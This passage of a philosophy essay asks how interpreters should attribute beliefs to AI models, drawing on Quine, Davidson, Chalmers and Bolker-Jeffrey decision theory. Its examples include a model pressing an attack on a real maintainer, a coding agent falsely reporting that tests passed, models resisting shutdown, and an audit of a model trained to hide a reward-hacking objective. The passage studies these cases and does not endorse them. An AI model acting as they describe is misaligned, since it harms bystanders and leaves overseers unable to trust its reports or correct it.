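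The two organisations did not argue about the harder question of what Mythos 5 believed about the maintainer after the corrections. D, the hypothetical interpreter who goes by a model's answers to direct questions, would say it believed the maintainer was real. C, who goes by what a model relies on when it acts, might say it believed the maintainer was simulated, or that it believed the maintainer was real but cared more about finishing the task. The evidence leaves both the belief and the desire uncertain, as Smith and colleagues warned it often would.

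D's standard has to specify which direct question counts, because the results differ with the question. When the researchers asked whether the attack would harm a real person, six of the seven models compared often said yes in circumstances where they also went on attacking. The mismatch was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

The principle of charity is no easier to apply. In the follow-up experiments, the maintainer was simulated, so an interpreter who maximises truth has some reason to say that Mythos 5 believed the maintainer was simulated. In the original incident, the maintainer was a real person, so the same interpreter has a reason to attribute the opposite belief. It would be strange for the model's beliefs to differ in this way if it had the same information both times. An interpreter who maximises intelligibility does better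 by asking what the model could reasonably have concluded from the information it had.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a study led by Anthropic, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams who knew nothing about its training to investigate it. The researchers were trying to create a case with a known answer, which the shutdown experiments and the Mythos 5 incident lacked.

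The researchers first trained the model on documents about supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws, and it went on to exploit others described only in the documents. They described its objective as doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

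Three of the four teams discovered this objective. They could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, whereas the fourth team could only send it messages and read the replies. The teams had different evidence, and sharing the training data would probably have been enough to convince the fourth.

An interpretationist may still ask why the objective the researchers tried to instil should count as the correct answer, since training often has unintended results. If the model had learned only a list of separate habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, it would have been wrong to say that it wanted to please reward models, whatever the researchers had intended. The best reason to attribute that goal is that it predicts the model will exploit flaws it was never rewarded for exploiting in training, which a list of habits would not predict. So the researchers were interpreters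 too, although with unusually good background knowledge.

Other descriptions might predict the model's behavior just as well. Perhaps the model was acting out the sort of AI system that the documents described, with no goal beyond playing that part. To distinguish this from a wish to please reward models, one would need a case where the two descriptions predict different behavior, for example by giving the model convincing evidence that the documents were wrong about what reward models like. If no such case existed, an interpretationist would have no reason to prefer the makers' description, whatever the makers had intended.

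### Looking inside the network

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that attributions of belief, desire and intention need to rest on observations of what a model does in many different contexts. They think inner evidence is given too large a role if we conclude from the three teams' success that the way to discover what a model believes is to look inside it.

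They mainly target the method of listing the features a belief should have and then searching the network for a state with those features. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, for example, require that the states be mostly accurate, fit together, work the same way across subjects, and guide what the model does. Researchers often look for these states with a probe, a small program that takes only the network's internal activity as input while the network processes a sentence. They train the probe on examples labelled true or false and then test it on new sentences. If it labels them correctly, they infer that the network itself represents which sentences are true.

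Probes for truth have had mixed results. One early probe worked on positive statements but failed when Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on negated ones, so it had not detected truth in general. Later studies of larger models found signals that carry over better to new topics. Even then, Friedman and Duede say, a probe may have picked up something that usually accompanies truth, such as what experts widely believe.

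Their deeper objection is that a probe cannot distinguish belief from what the philosopher Michael Bratman called acceptance, which is taking something for granted for the purpose of acting. A lawyer preparing a defence may accept that a client is innocent without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay fairly constant across contexts, while acceptance varies with the practical stakes. An inner state that guides a model's output and fits with its other states could be either. To tell which, researchers would have to vary the evidence and the stakes separately and watch what the model does.

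This distinction gives C and D another way to understand Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model said more often that the maintainer was simulated as it got further into the task, although the evidence didn't support this. Strong evidence that the maintainer was real did little to stop the attack. This is roughly what we would expect if the model merely accepted, for the sake of the task, that nobody real was involved. It might still have believed that the maintainer was real, as its answers suggested, without using that belief in its planning. The experiments compare the model's behaviour across contexts, as Friedman and Duede recommend, but they don't establish this reading.

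Philosophers who favour examining a model's internal workings have a practical argument. As Friedman and Duede report, Goldstein and Levinstein point out that we have much less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but perfect access to their internals. The hidden-objective exercise gives this argument some support, because the team that could only converse with the model failed. Internal evidence can also show what a model would do in situations nobody has tried.

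However, Friedman and Duede want to keep these tools and combine them with what the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo calls severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. They also include a model's training among the contexts that researchers should vary, so the fourth team's messages were a narrow sample of the behaviour they have in mind. DeepMind's threat of replacement shows how hard it is to make a test severe, because a model with a survival drive could have passed simply by not taking the threat seriously.

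How far this dispute is about the standard of interpretation depends on whether the two sides are representationalists or interpretationists. A representationalist treats behaviour only as evidence of belief, whereas an interpretationist cares about internal activity because it helps to predict behaviour. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) calls belief and desire "shallow" concepts, which apply largely regardless of how a system is built, unlike "deep" concepts, which are sensitive to its construction. Interpretationists can agree with this claim, but Friedman and Duede's objection does not depend on it. They argue mainly that existing probes fail to rule out alternatives, which should worry a representationalist too.

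Their paper also contains a disagreement in which both sides start from the same data. The philosopher Iwan Williams considered studies of how Claude plans the last word of a rhyming couplet. When the model had apparently settled on one word, such as "hat", an alternative such as "cat" could still influence the line. Williams took this as a sign that the model's states lack the commitment that human intentions involve. Friedman and Duede reply that sensible people often keep a backup plan open and shape their main plan around it, so the influence of "cat" may be compatible with an intention to write "hat".

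### Which disputes survive

| Dispute | Source of the disagreement | Would pooling the facts end it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether models resisted shutdown to survive or to finish the maths | Evidence | Mostly; the reruns already brought the two sides close |
| Why newer Claude models attack less than Mythos 5 | Evidence, and background knowledge of training | Probably |
| What objective the specially trained model had | Evidence | Yes, as far as the four teams were concerned |
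| Whether probes can show that a model has beliefs | Evidence, and partly the standard | Only in part |
| Whether Claude intends its rhymes | Mainly the standard | Perhaps not |

None of the three disputes about a model's conduct supports the relativist's argument much. The dispute about probes partly remains, but this is because some of the participants are representationalists, who reject the argument's first step.

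The disagreement about the rhyming couplet is closest to the kind of case the objection requires, since both sides accept the same findings and disagree about what commitment requires. But Friedman and Duede do not insist that their reading is correct, and they think that observing the model in more contexts would help. Williams was looking for internal representations with the features of an intention. An interpretationist could borrow both standards, but nobody in this exchange defended them as rival accounts of the best interpretation.

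Mythos 5 after the 16 corrections might be a better example for relativists. Its answers and its actions suggested different beliefs about the maintainer, and more runs of the same experiments would probably not resolve the conflict. So far the published analyses have described what the model said and did without treating either as the test of what it believed.

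## Indeterminate, relative or merely verbal

C and D know everything relevant about the coding model and still disagree about whether it believes that two tests failed. The belief may be indeterminate, in which case neither is entitled to a verdict. It may be relative to an interpreter, in which case each is right by their own standard. Or C and D may mean different things by "believes" and not really disagree about the model.

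### Quine's translators

The idea that belief could be indeterminate comes from W. V. Quine's work on translation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* sets out his best-known example. A translator meets a speaker of an unknown language, who says "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. When she tries the word on him in other situations, he agrees to it if a rabbit is in view and rejects it if there is only an owl, so she translates it as "rabbit". A second translator suspects that the speaker's people recognise only parts, not whole objects, and translates it as "undetached rabbit part". Wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts, so the speaker's answers fit both translations equally well.

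*Quine’s indeterminacies* (2013) quotes Quine as writing that whether two expressions are alike in meaning has no determinate answer, "known or unknown", beyond what people's dispositions to speak can settle. So he did not think the translators simply lacked evidence. His conclusion depends on his view that behaviour is the only physical fact relevant to translation. Someone who follows Lewis and also counts what happens inside the speaker's head has more evidence, and may find fewer ties.

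Darmstadter (1974), in *Indeterminacy of Translation and Indeterminacy of Belief*, explains how the problem extends from meaning to belief. Suppose a foreigner sincerely agrees with a sentence, and two equally good translation schemes render it as A, which is true, and as B, which is false. We would normally say that the foreigner believes whatever the sentence means. But then the belief that A and the belief that B are both identical to the foreigner's belief, and so to each other, even though one is true and the other false. Quine blamed this result on the ordinary notion of belief, and doubted that it makes sense to ask which of the two the foreigner really believes.

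This stems from the trade-off between belief and meaning that Davidson's interpreter also faced. *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, by Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, describes his solution as holding one of the two fixed. Different choices about what to hold fixed can produce different interpretations. In the test-report example, on M, "passed" has its ordinary meaning and the model has a false belief. On another interpretation, W (for "word"), the model correctly believes that two tests failed, but by "passed" it means only that the tests ran to the end, so its report is sincere.

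A developer could probably rule out W by checking how the model uses "passed" elsewhere. Darmstadter thought checks of this kind would break most such ties. People predict one another partly by imagining what they themselves would do if they agreed to the same sentences, and a person with the wrong scheme will keep making wrong predictions. He admitted that his argument made this only somewhat probable. It also doesn't break the tie between C and D, who make the same predictions.

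### What the best interpretations have in common

An interpretationist can state the indeterminacy diagnosis precisely with supervaluation, a technique philosophers use for vague words. An attribution is determinately true if every best interpretation makes it true, determinately false if none does, and indeterminate otherwise.

Suppose that a single standard, such as predictive success, puts L, M and W in a three-way tie for best. (For M to tie, it needs some explanation of why the model names the failed tests when asked. Perhaps the model repeats what the log contains without accepting it.) The rule then gives these results:

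| Attribution | L | M | W | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model believes that it ran the tests | True | True | True | Determinately true |
| The model believes that two tests failed | True | False | True | Indeterminate |
| The model lied | True | False | False | Indeterminate |
| The model either believes that two tests failed or believes that all of them passed | True | True | True | Determinately true |
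| The model believes that every test failed | False | False | False | Determinately false |

The second attribution is indeterminate even though two of the three interpretations support it, because the rule requires all three to agree. In the fourth row, it is determinately true that the model has one belief or the other, but not determinately true that it has either one in particular. Some philosophers dislike this feature of supervaluation, but it preserves the sensible idea that the model had some view of how the tests went.

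Much of the indeterminacy that this rule allows is harmless to interpretationism. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who arrives at the office and says they left their keycard at home. There may be no deeper truth about whether this person believes it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or on a flat surface somewhere. By the supervaluational rule, they determinately believe that the keycard is at home, but it is indeterminate what they believe about where in the home it is.

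None of this makes the verdicts relative to an interpreter. The verdict column is the same for every interpreter, including one who prefers L, because it takes all the best interpretations into account. Someone who says the model lied claims more than the facts support, and so does someone who says it made an honest mistake. Step 6 of the six-step argument therefore doesn't follow, even though the interpretations are incompatible and none is privileged.

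### Curry's "intersubjective indeterminacy"

Curry says that interpretationists should accept the "intersubjective indeterminacy" of belief, which is a form of relativity despite its name. He calls a question intersubjectively determinate if it has the same answer from every point of view that tracks the truth, even if that answer is not a clear yes or no. He points out that a functionalist, who identifies beliefs by their causal role inside the believer, could allow that it is vague whether the parishioner believes in the resurrection. It would then be vague from every point of view, and so intersubjectively determinate. The verdicts in the table are also determinate in this sense, including the two marked "indeterminate".

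In Curry's case, the priest truly attributes the belief and the deacon truly denies it. If the belief were indeterminate in Quine's way, both men should withdraw their verdicts once they understand their situation. On Curry's view, both can keep their verdicts, and each can recognise that the other's is accurate by the other's conception of belief. If the deacon later came to think as the priest does, the parishioner would believe in the resurrection relative to the deacon, without having changed at all. The deacon's earlier verdict would remain true relative to his earlier outlook. By contrast, nothing in the table changes when an interpreter changes his mind.

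The same case can be described as indeterminate or as relative. Dennett held that if two schemes of interpretation predicted a person's behaviour equally well, no deeper fact could show which gave the person's real beliefs. In a footnote, Curry restates this as two facts, each relative to one interpreter's scheme and both perfectly objective. The two descriptions sound very different, but they concern the same person behaving in the same way.

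When the interpreters share a standard, "no fact" is the better description. L and M are equally good by that standard, so any reason an interpreter has for picking L supports M just as well. It would be odd if an arbitrary choice made L true for the person who made it. But C and D each have a reason for their choice, because L is better by D's standard and M is better by C's. The relativist can therefore say that truth is relative to the standard.

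### Banning the word "believes"

Before accepting either diagnosis, we should check whether C and D mean different things by the same words. *Verbal Disputes*, by Chalmers, begins with William James's story about a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves so as to keep the tree between them. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to one side, behind it and on the other side. Once people distinguish these two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

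Chalmers counts a dispute as verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. He tests for this by banning the expression and seeing whether they can still state a disagreement that was part of the original one. Two people who argue about whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer will still disagree about whether he used a knife on his ex-wife if "murderer" is banned. But banning "planet" may leave people who argue about whether Pluto is a planet with nothing to disagree about.

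In his paper on interpreting AI, Chalmers suggests that there are several notions close to the ordinary notion of belief, which he labels belief1, belief2 and so on, and that disputes over which of them is really belief will be at least partly verbal. He adds that there may be substantive disputes about which systems can have each kind of state. He was discussing whether AI systems have beliefs at all, but his suggestion also fits the disagreement between C and D well. Say that a model "answer-believes" what it tells people who ask it directly, and "action-believes" what it relies on when it acts. C and D can then agree that the model answer-believes that two tests failed and action-believes that they passed.

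The ban also has to cover "lied", "mistaken" and "thinks", since these words imply beliefs. With them banned, C and D no longer disagree about what the model will do or what is happening inside it. They might still disagree about whether to hold its developer responsible for a dishonest product, which is a question about values.

A verbal dispute can still have consequences. Chalmers mentions contracts and laws, since whether somebody has broken one may depend on what a word means. If a company promised customers that its agents would never assert what they believe to be false, C and D's dispute could end up in court. But the court would have to decide what the promise meant, and another experiment on the model would not help it do that.

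Most real disputes about AI models leave something substantive to disagree about even when the word "believes" is banned. A and B would still disagree about whether the log recorded the failures before or after the point where it was cut off. Smith and colleagues describe another such case. They told Google's Gemini, in its instructions, that it was Qwen, a model from another company. When it then called itself Qwen, it might have been lying, playing a role or expressing a belief changed by the instructions. Without the word "believes", one can still ask what it takes to make Gemini drop the claim.

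The answer depended on the instructions. When other scenarios assigned Gemini a character in a story, telling it to stop roleplaying almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. When it was plainly instructed to be Qwen, it was much harder to get it to drop that identity, although strong evidence that it couldn't be Qwen sometimes worked. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. The researchers concluded that the plain instruction had probably changed its belief. Someone could accept all these results and still insist on calling the state very stubborn role-play, but the dispute would then be close to verbal.

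The verbal diagnosis is a serious problem for Curry. The priest and the deacon agree about all the parishioner's dispositions, so the ban leaves them only the practical question of how to counsel her. Curry compares them to philosophers who agree on the empirical facts about race but disagree about whether it is real because they define "race" differently. This sounds very like the squirrel dispute. Boghossian's relativist claims to have discovered an *unexpected* relation, but it is no surprise that a sentence's truth depends on what its words mean.

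Curry could reply that the priest and the deacon share a concept of belief, that of taking the world to be a certain way, and differ only over which dispositions amount to it. However, Chalmers has a version of the squirrel story in which both sides intend "go round" to mean whatever it means in their community. They then share a meaning, and one side is wrong about what it is, yet the dispute still seems verbal. To avoid the conclusion that the priest and the deacon's dispute is merely verbal, Curry needs a meaning of "believes" that they share and that makes both of them right. Both conditions are hard to meet together, and the parable doesn't show that "believes" has such a meaning.

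Chalmers allows one exception to his test. Some words may express concepts so basic that people who can't use the word can no longer state a real disagreement. He thinks "good" might be an example in a language with no other moral terms. A representationalist might say the same of "believes". Interpretationists can't easily say this, because they hold that other facts, together with a standard of interpretation, determine what a system believes. They should be able to state those facts without using "believes".

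A dispute can also be verbal because a term is indeterminate. *Illusionism and a posteriori physicalism* reaches this conclusion about two camps in the philosophy of consciousness, who "differ only about how to make an indeterminate term precise". C and D may be in the same position. Speakers never had to settle what a system believes when its answers and actions differ so completely, and C and D have made "believes" precise in different ways. If so, the unqualified claim that the model believes two tests failed is indeterminate, and the argument about it is verbal. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, notes that the right response to a merely verbal dispute seems to be to declare it over.

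### When neither interpreter sees a tie

Most interpretationists want to keep the principle that two systems can't differ in their beliefs unless they or their surroundings differ physically. Philosophers call this the supervenience of belief on the physical. Indeterminacy might seem to threaten this principle, but Byrne argues that his version of interpretivism supports it, because an ideal interpreter would surely not interpret two systems differently without some physical difference.

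But suppose that two copies of the coding model, with identical weights and identical surroundings, produce the same false report, and that L and M are tied. For a case like this, Byrne says that the interpreter should choose neither L nor M, and should report of both copies that it is indeterminate whether they believe that the tests failed. If she instead chose L for one copy and M for the other, as the tie might seem to permit, the copies would have different beliefs with no physical difference between them. Because she treats them alike, belief still depends only on the physical facts.

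This works well for an interpreter who recognises a tie, but C and D each think there isn't one. C's standard ranks M first and D's ranks L first, so neither has a reason to report that the belief is indeterminate. Supervenience doesn't give them a reason either. C would say that both copies believe the tests passed, and D would say that both believe two tests failed. Each interpreter treats physical duplicates alike, as Byrne requires, but they still contradict each other.

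The obvious repair is to apply the supervaluational rule to standards as well, so that an attribution is determinately true only if it is true on every interpretation that at least one acceptable standard ranks best. C's standard ranks M best and D's ranks L best, so it is indeterminate whether the model believes that two tests failed. That verdict holds for both C and D, and each has claimed too much.

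It is hard to say which standards are acceptable, though some are easy to exclude. Curry imagines a priest who counts people as believing in the resurrection only if they support the right football team and don't laugh at his toupee, which is plainly not a standard for belief. But C might say something similar about D's standard, on the ground that a model can easily say things it doesn't believe, and D might say it about C's. If each excludes the other's standard, C will conclude that the model determinately believes that the tests passed, and D that it determinately believes two of them failed. They will then be disagreeing about which standards to count. A very tolerant policy would avoid this, but it would let one eccentric standard make almost any belief indeterminate.

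## Disagreements that are only differences of scale

Two people who report the air temperature as 32 degrees and 0 degrees contradict each other only if they are using the same scale. Perhaps some interpreters who seem to disagree about an AI model are likewise using different scales. Their interpretations would then be compatible, and the argument for relativism would fail at step 4, which requires incompatible ones. This reply relies on the measurement-theoretic view, a theory of what people do when they attribute beliefs.

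### Sentences in place of numbers

On this view, attributing a belief is like measuring a temperature. Measuring temperature means assigning numbers to objects so that relations among the numbers match relations among the objects, with hotter objects getting higher numbers. An interpreter likewise assigns sentences or propositions to a believer so that the logical relations among them match relations among the believer's states of mind.

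Swoyer (1991), in *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning*, gives a general account of representations that share a structure with what they represent. This shared structure lets people draw conclusions about a thing by reasoning about its representation. For example, "Lu is a professor of French history" entails "Lu is a professor", so someone who attributes the first belief to a language model can expect the model to act on the second too.

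Three technical terms make the comparison more exact. A representation theorem states the conditions under which numbers can represent a set of facts. A uniqueness theorem states how any two such representations are related. An admissible transformation converts one such representation into another while preserving everything the measurement represents.

To convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, one multiplies by 1.8 and adds 32, so 10, 20 and 30 become 50, 68 and 86. The conversion preserves the order of the temperatures and the equality of the two gaps. It doesn't preserve ratios, since 20 is twice 10 but 68 is not twice 50, so it makes no sense to say that something at 20°C is twice as hot as something at 10°C. Ratios of weights are preserved, because converting pounds to kilograms only involves multiplying. In general, only what every admissible transformation preserves is a fact about the object,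 and the rest comes from the choice of scale. This is similar to the supervaluational rule for indeterminate beliefs, except that someone who reports a reading of 32 degrees doesn't have to withdraw it, only say which scale they used.

In *The Measure of Mind*, Matthews develops the view as an alternative to representationalism. An object at 20 degrees doesn't contain the number 20, and likewise a believer need not contain anything that resembles the sentence we use to describe the belief. If so, failing to find such a structure inside a neural network doesn't show that the network lacks the belief.

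### Davidson's use of the analogy

In "What is Present to the Mind?" (1989), Davidson pointed out that people could say everything they want about weight by comparing objects. In the time of William I, for example, a pound weighed as much as 7,680 grains of wheat. Numbers are more convenient, but they belong to the people weighing, not to the object. Likewise, the sentence in a belief attribution belongs to the person making it. Davidson could say that Sebastian believes Naples is north of San Francisco even if Sebastian knew no English. A French speaker might attribute the same belief with a different sentence, much as one jeweller weighs a diamond in carats and another in ounces.

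Davidson used the analogy to answer John Searle and Jerry Fodor. Searle found it incomprehensible that two quite different interpretations of the same thought could both be correct, and Fodor thought this sort of indeterminacy threatened the reality of beliefs. Davidson replied that temperature has both a Celsius and a Fahrenheit value, and nobody doubts that it is real for that reason. He thought his critics had assumed that the believer's mind must grasp whatever object we use to identify the belief, so that a different object would mean a different belief.

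In an example from Davidson's "Indeterminism and Antirealism" (1997), one interpreter takes a speaker's word "Rome" to refer to Rome, and "is a city in Italy" to apply to Italian cities. Another takes "Rome" to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" to apply to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. "Rome is a city in Italy" is true under the same conditions on both interpretations. A mistake arises only if someone combines the first reading of the name with the second reading of the predicate, which is like subtracting a Celsius reading from a Fahrenheit one.

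Davidson also accepted a kind of indeterminacy that fits the analogy less well. He often called things green that other people called blue. Perhaps he was wrong about their colours, or perhaps he used the words slightly differently, and there may be no way to decide. The test-report example is similar, since the model has a false belief on M but uses "passed" in an unusual sense on W. Some of Davidson's remarks about colour are false on one account and true on the other, whereas converting a correct temperature reading to another scale never makes it incorrect. *On the nature of meaning and its indeterminacy* (1995) therefore distinguishes indeterminacy of reference, as in the Rome example, from indeterminacy of truth, and asks whether measurement theory has an equivalent for both.

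Curry describes Davidson as allowing only what Quine called "weak" indeterminacy, the kind found in temperature readings. The air is either below freezing or not, whatever scale is used, and Davidson thought that someone likewise either has a particular attitude or does not. This is hard to reconcile with what he said about green and blue, unless being mistaken about a colour is not part of the attitude.

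Davidson admitted that the analogy fails in one essential respect. Two people can agree on the properties of numbers before they measure anything, but they cannot agree on what their sentences mean without already interpreting each other. So interpreters have no independent way to convert one person's attributions into another's. Decision theory avoids this difficulty because both interpreters report their results in numbers that are related by a known formula.

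### Two credences from the same preferences

Richard Jeffrey's theory in *The Logic of Decision* starts from an agent's preferences among propositions. Joyce (2000) explains in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* that the agent prefers X to Y if it would rather learn that X is true than that Y is. The utility of a proposition is the average utility of the different ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities.

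The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem for this theory. If the agent's preferences meet certain conditions, a probability function P, which gives the agent's credences (degrees of belief), and a utility function U together represent them. The agent must be able to rank any two propositions it regards as possible. If X and Y are incompatible, "X or Y" must not rank above both or below both. To test whether two equally desirable propositions are also equally probable, one can combine each with a third proposition that is either more or less desirable than they are, and check whether the agent is indifferent between the combinations. The conditions also require this test to give the same result whichever third proposition one chooses.

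Bolker's uniqueness theorem, which appears in Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, identifies all the other pairs that represent the same preferences. They are the pairs P′ and U′ such that, for some constants a, b, c and d:

P′(X) = P(X) × (cU(X) + d)

U′(X) = (aU(X) + b) / (cU(X) + d)

The constants must make ad − bc positive, and cU(X) + d must be positive for every proposition X in the ranking. If X is a tautology, a proposition that is true whatever happens, cU(X) + d must equal 1, because a tautology has probability 1 on any scale.

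Suppose two interpreters, E and F, know all the preferences of a coding agent that has just repaired a program. E reports that the agent has credence 0.5 that the repair works and that it assigns utility 1 to the repair working and −1 to it failing. F converts E's interpretation into another one using the constants a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1. The multiplier in the table is cU + d.

| Proposition | E's credence | E's utility | Multiplier | F's credence | F's utility |
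|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The repair works and the user keeps it | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| The repair works | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| The repair works but the user discards it | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| The repair works or it doesn't | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The repair fails and the user notices | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.19 | −0.67 |
| The repair fails | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −2 |
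| The repair fails and reaches customers | 0.25 | −1.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | −6 |

Both interpreters rank the seven propositions in the same order, and they would also agree about any combination of them. But F assigns the agent a credence of 0.75 that the repair works. Compared with E, F thinks the agent considers failure less likely but would mind it more. These differences cancel out because preferences depend on credence multiplied by utility, and that product is 0.5 for the repair's working and −0.5 for its failing under both interpretations.

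A third interpreter could set c to −0.5 and report a credence of 0.25. If the agent cares only about the four detailed outcomes in the table, its preferences are compatible with any credence between one-sixth and five-sixths that the repair works.

Some facts about credence survive these changes. If two propositions are equally desirable, every interpretation gives the same ratio between their probabilities, because both get the same multiplier. A proposition that is as desirable as a tautology keeps the same probability. In the table, E and F would both give a credence of 0.5 to the proposition that the repair either works but the user discards it, or fails and the user notices.

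### When there is only one credence

The agent's preferences would determine its credences uniquely if its utilities had no upper or lower limit. If c were positive, some sufficiently bad proposition would make cU + d negative, and if c were negative, some sufficiently good one would. So c would have to be zero, which would leave the probabilities unchanged. Bolker describes the difference geometrically in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*. The candidates for the probability function either all lie along one line or fill a two-dimensional region. If they lie along one line, only one of them gives a tautology probability 1, as we require.

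It is unclear whether any agent could have unbounded preferences. Joyce thinks there are compelling reasons never to have them, such as the St Petersburg paradox, in which someone with unlimited utilities would value a gamble infinitely. Broome replies in effect that constructing the gamble requires artificially chosen probabilities, which Jeffrey's theory doesn't allow. But he also says it is unclear what would make preferences unbounded, since having no best and no worst prospect isn't enough.

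Rival theories, such as Leonard Savage's, derive unique probabilities from preferences among gambles. An experimenter might ask whether the coding agent would rather have a prize if the repair works or the same prize if it fails. Indifference would seem to show that the agent's credence is 0.5, as E says. But the test works only if the prize is worth the same to the agent either way and learning which bet it has doesn't change its confidence in the repair. If both conditions hold on E's interpretation, neither holds on F's, so F can accept the result and still say the credence is 0.75. Joyce argues that these theories get unique probabilities only by making implausible assumptions about how many kinds of prospect an agent can compare. Broome adds that some of the necessary gambles are causally impossible, such as letting a coin toss determine tomorrow's weather.

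A better solution is to get evidence about the agent's confidence that doesn't come from its preferences. In the example, if the agent is exactly as confident that the repair works as that it fails, c must be zero and E is right. If it is more confident that the repair works, c must be positive and its credence must be between a half and five-sixths. More generally, Joyce cites a theorem by C. Villegas that if a complete and sufficiently fine-grained ranking of propositions by confidence meets certain conditions, it fits exactly one probability function.

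Temperature had a similar history. Once physicists had a theory that included an absolute zero, ratios of temperatures became meaningful on the kelvin scale, and fewer transformations counted as admissible.

### Whether 0.5 and 0.75 describe the same state

E and F have a good case that they describe the agent equally well. They agree about every preference, and each can derive the other's whole interpretation from their own. The conversion requires the whole interpretation because a credence of 0.5 on E's scale becomes 0.75 on F's for one proposition and stays at 0.5 for another. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar point about two accounts of how desirable things are once one has learned something new. He shows that they differ only in scaling, and compares choosing between them to arguing about whether temperature is really in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

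However, Celsius and Fahrenheit always agree about which of two objects is hotter, whereas E and F disagree about whether the agent is more confident that the repair works than that it fails. The third interpreter says that the agent is more confident that it fails. If only what stays the same under every admissible transformation is a fact, there is no fact about whether the agent expects its repair to work. Few people ever thought that ratios of Celsius temperatures were meaningful, but almost everyone thinks that an agent can expect one thing more than another.

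Joyce gives a further reason to think that preferences don't fully determine beliefs. If they did, an agent with strong desires could have a view about whether a very good outcome was more likely than a very bad one, but an agent with milder desires could not. He finds this absurd. A Buddhist who had extinguished all desire could still think some events unlikely and treat one thing as evidence for another. Joyce regards the idea that preferences determine beliefs as a holdover from behaviourism.

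E's and F's interpretations also have different implications for the agent's honesty. Suppose someone believes a proposition only if their credence in it is at least 0.7, and the agent tells the user that the repair works. The agent is sincere according to F and bluffing according to E. E and F could avoid contradiction by saying that the agent is sincere on F's scale but not on E's. We expect a temperature reading to depend on a scale, but a user who asks whether the agent was bluffing doesn't expect the answer to depend on one.

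One can instead treat the whole range of credences as the agent's actual state. A comment on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an online article that compares Savage's theory with Jeffrey's, calls the lack of uniqueness a built-in form of imprecision. On this reading, the agent has no exact credence in the repair, and E and F are both too specific. The credence would then be indeterminate, just as a belief is when the best interpretations disagree about it.

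Which diagnosis is right depends on what an interpretation must account for. Someone who thinks it only has to fit the agent's preferences can treat E's 0.5 and F's 0.75 as equivalent. Someone who follows Lewis in also counting what goes on inside the agent might find a reason to choose between them. Davidson's principle of charity might also provide one. If three-quarters of the agent's repairs work, F's interpretation makes the agent's confidence match its record, while E's makes the agent too pessimistic. The interpretationist therefore needs a standard of interpretation before deciding which transformations are admissible.

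### Different patterns

Curry denies that the measurement analogy explains the dispute between his priest and deacon. In a footnote, he says that their conceptions of belief pick out substantially different patterns in the parishioner's dispositions, so the priest and deacon are not describing one pattern on two scales.

If C and D differed only in scale, each could work out the other's verdicts from their own, just as anyone who knows a Fahrenheit temperature can calculate the Celsius one without looking at the object again. Suppose that a second model names the two failed tests when asked, as the coding model does, but unlike it does not rely on the repaired code when planning further work. D goes by answers, and so gives the same verdict on both models, that they believe the tests failed. C goes by what a model relies on, and so gives different verdicts. No formula could convert D's verdicts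 into C's, because D's are the same for both models.

C and D could make up for this by describing each model more fully. If both listed everything the models do, their lists would agree. But the lists would then be supplying the missing facts, and the two verdicts about belief would still not be equivalent. Davidson's defence of realism assumes that competing interpretations capture all the same significant facts, and C's and D's verdicts don't.

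### How much disagreement about AI this explains

The measurement view easily explains how interpreters can attribute the same belief in different languages or wordings. It also explains disputes about which numbers to assign to an AI agent's goals. If one researcher assigns utilities of 1 and 2 to two outcomes and another assigns 10 and 20, they may agree about everything the agent wants. In the Jeffrey-Bolker case, some disagreements about how confident an agent is are also only differences of scale, provided that the interpreters' only evidence is the agent's preferences.

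Bolker's theorem applies to an agent with complete and consistent preferences, which real models may lack. If a model's preferences shift with the wording of a question, as Goldstein and Levinstein's worry about instability suggests, there may be no pair of credences and utilities that represents them, and so nothing for the transformations to preserve. Interpreters of AI systems can also often ask a model how likely it thinks something is, or look for signs of confidence in its internal activity. This evidence may be unreliable, but if it has any weight, an interpretation that fits it is better than one that ignores it.

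Some disagreements only resemble E and F's. After AISI's corrections, Mythos 5 may have doubted that the maintainer was real but minded harming real people, or it may have believed the maintainer was real and cared little about the harm. As with E and F, a difference in belief offsets a difference in desire. But E and F agree about every preference, while these two descriptions only have to agree about the model's decision to attack. They might well imply different choices elsewhere, such as how much of its task the model would give up to spare someone it was certain was real. If so, they are rival hypotheses that further experiments could test.

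The choice between L and M is even less like a difference of scale. A transformation that swapped them would preserve the model's behaviour but change whether the model counts as honest, which is what the developer wanted to know. C and D could call it admissible only if they first agreed that an interpretation need not preserve the difference between a lie and a mistake.

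## Naturalness as a way to break ties

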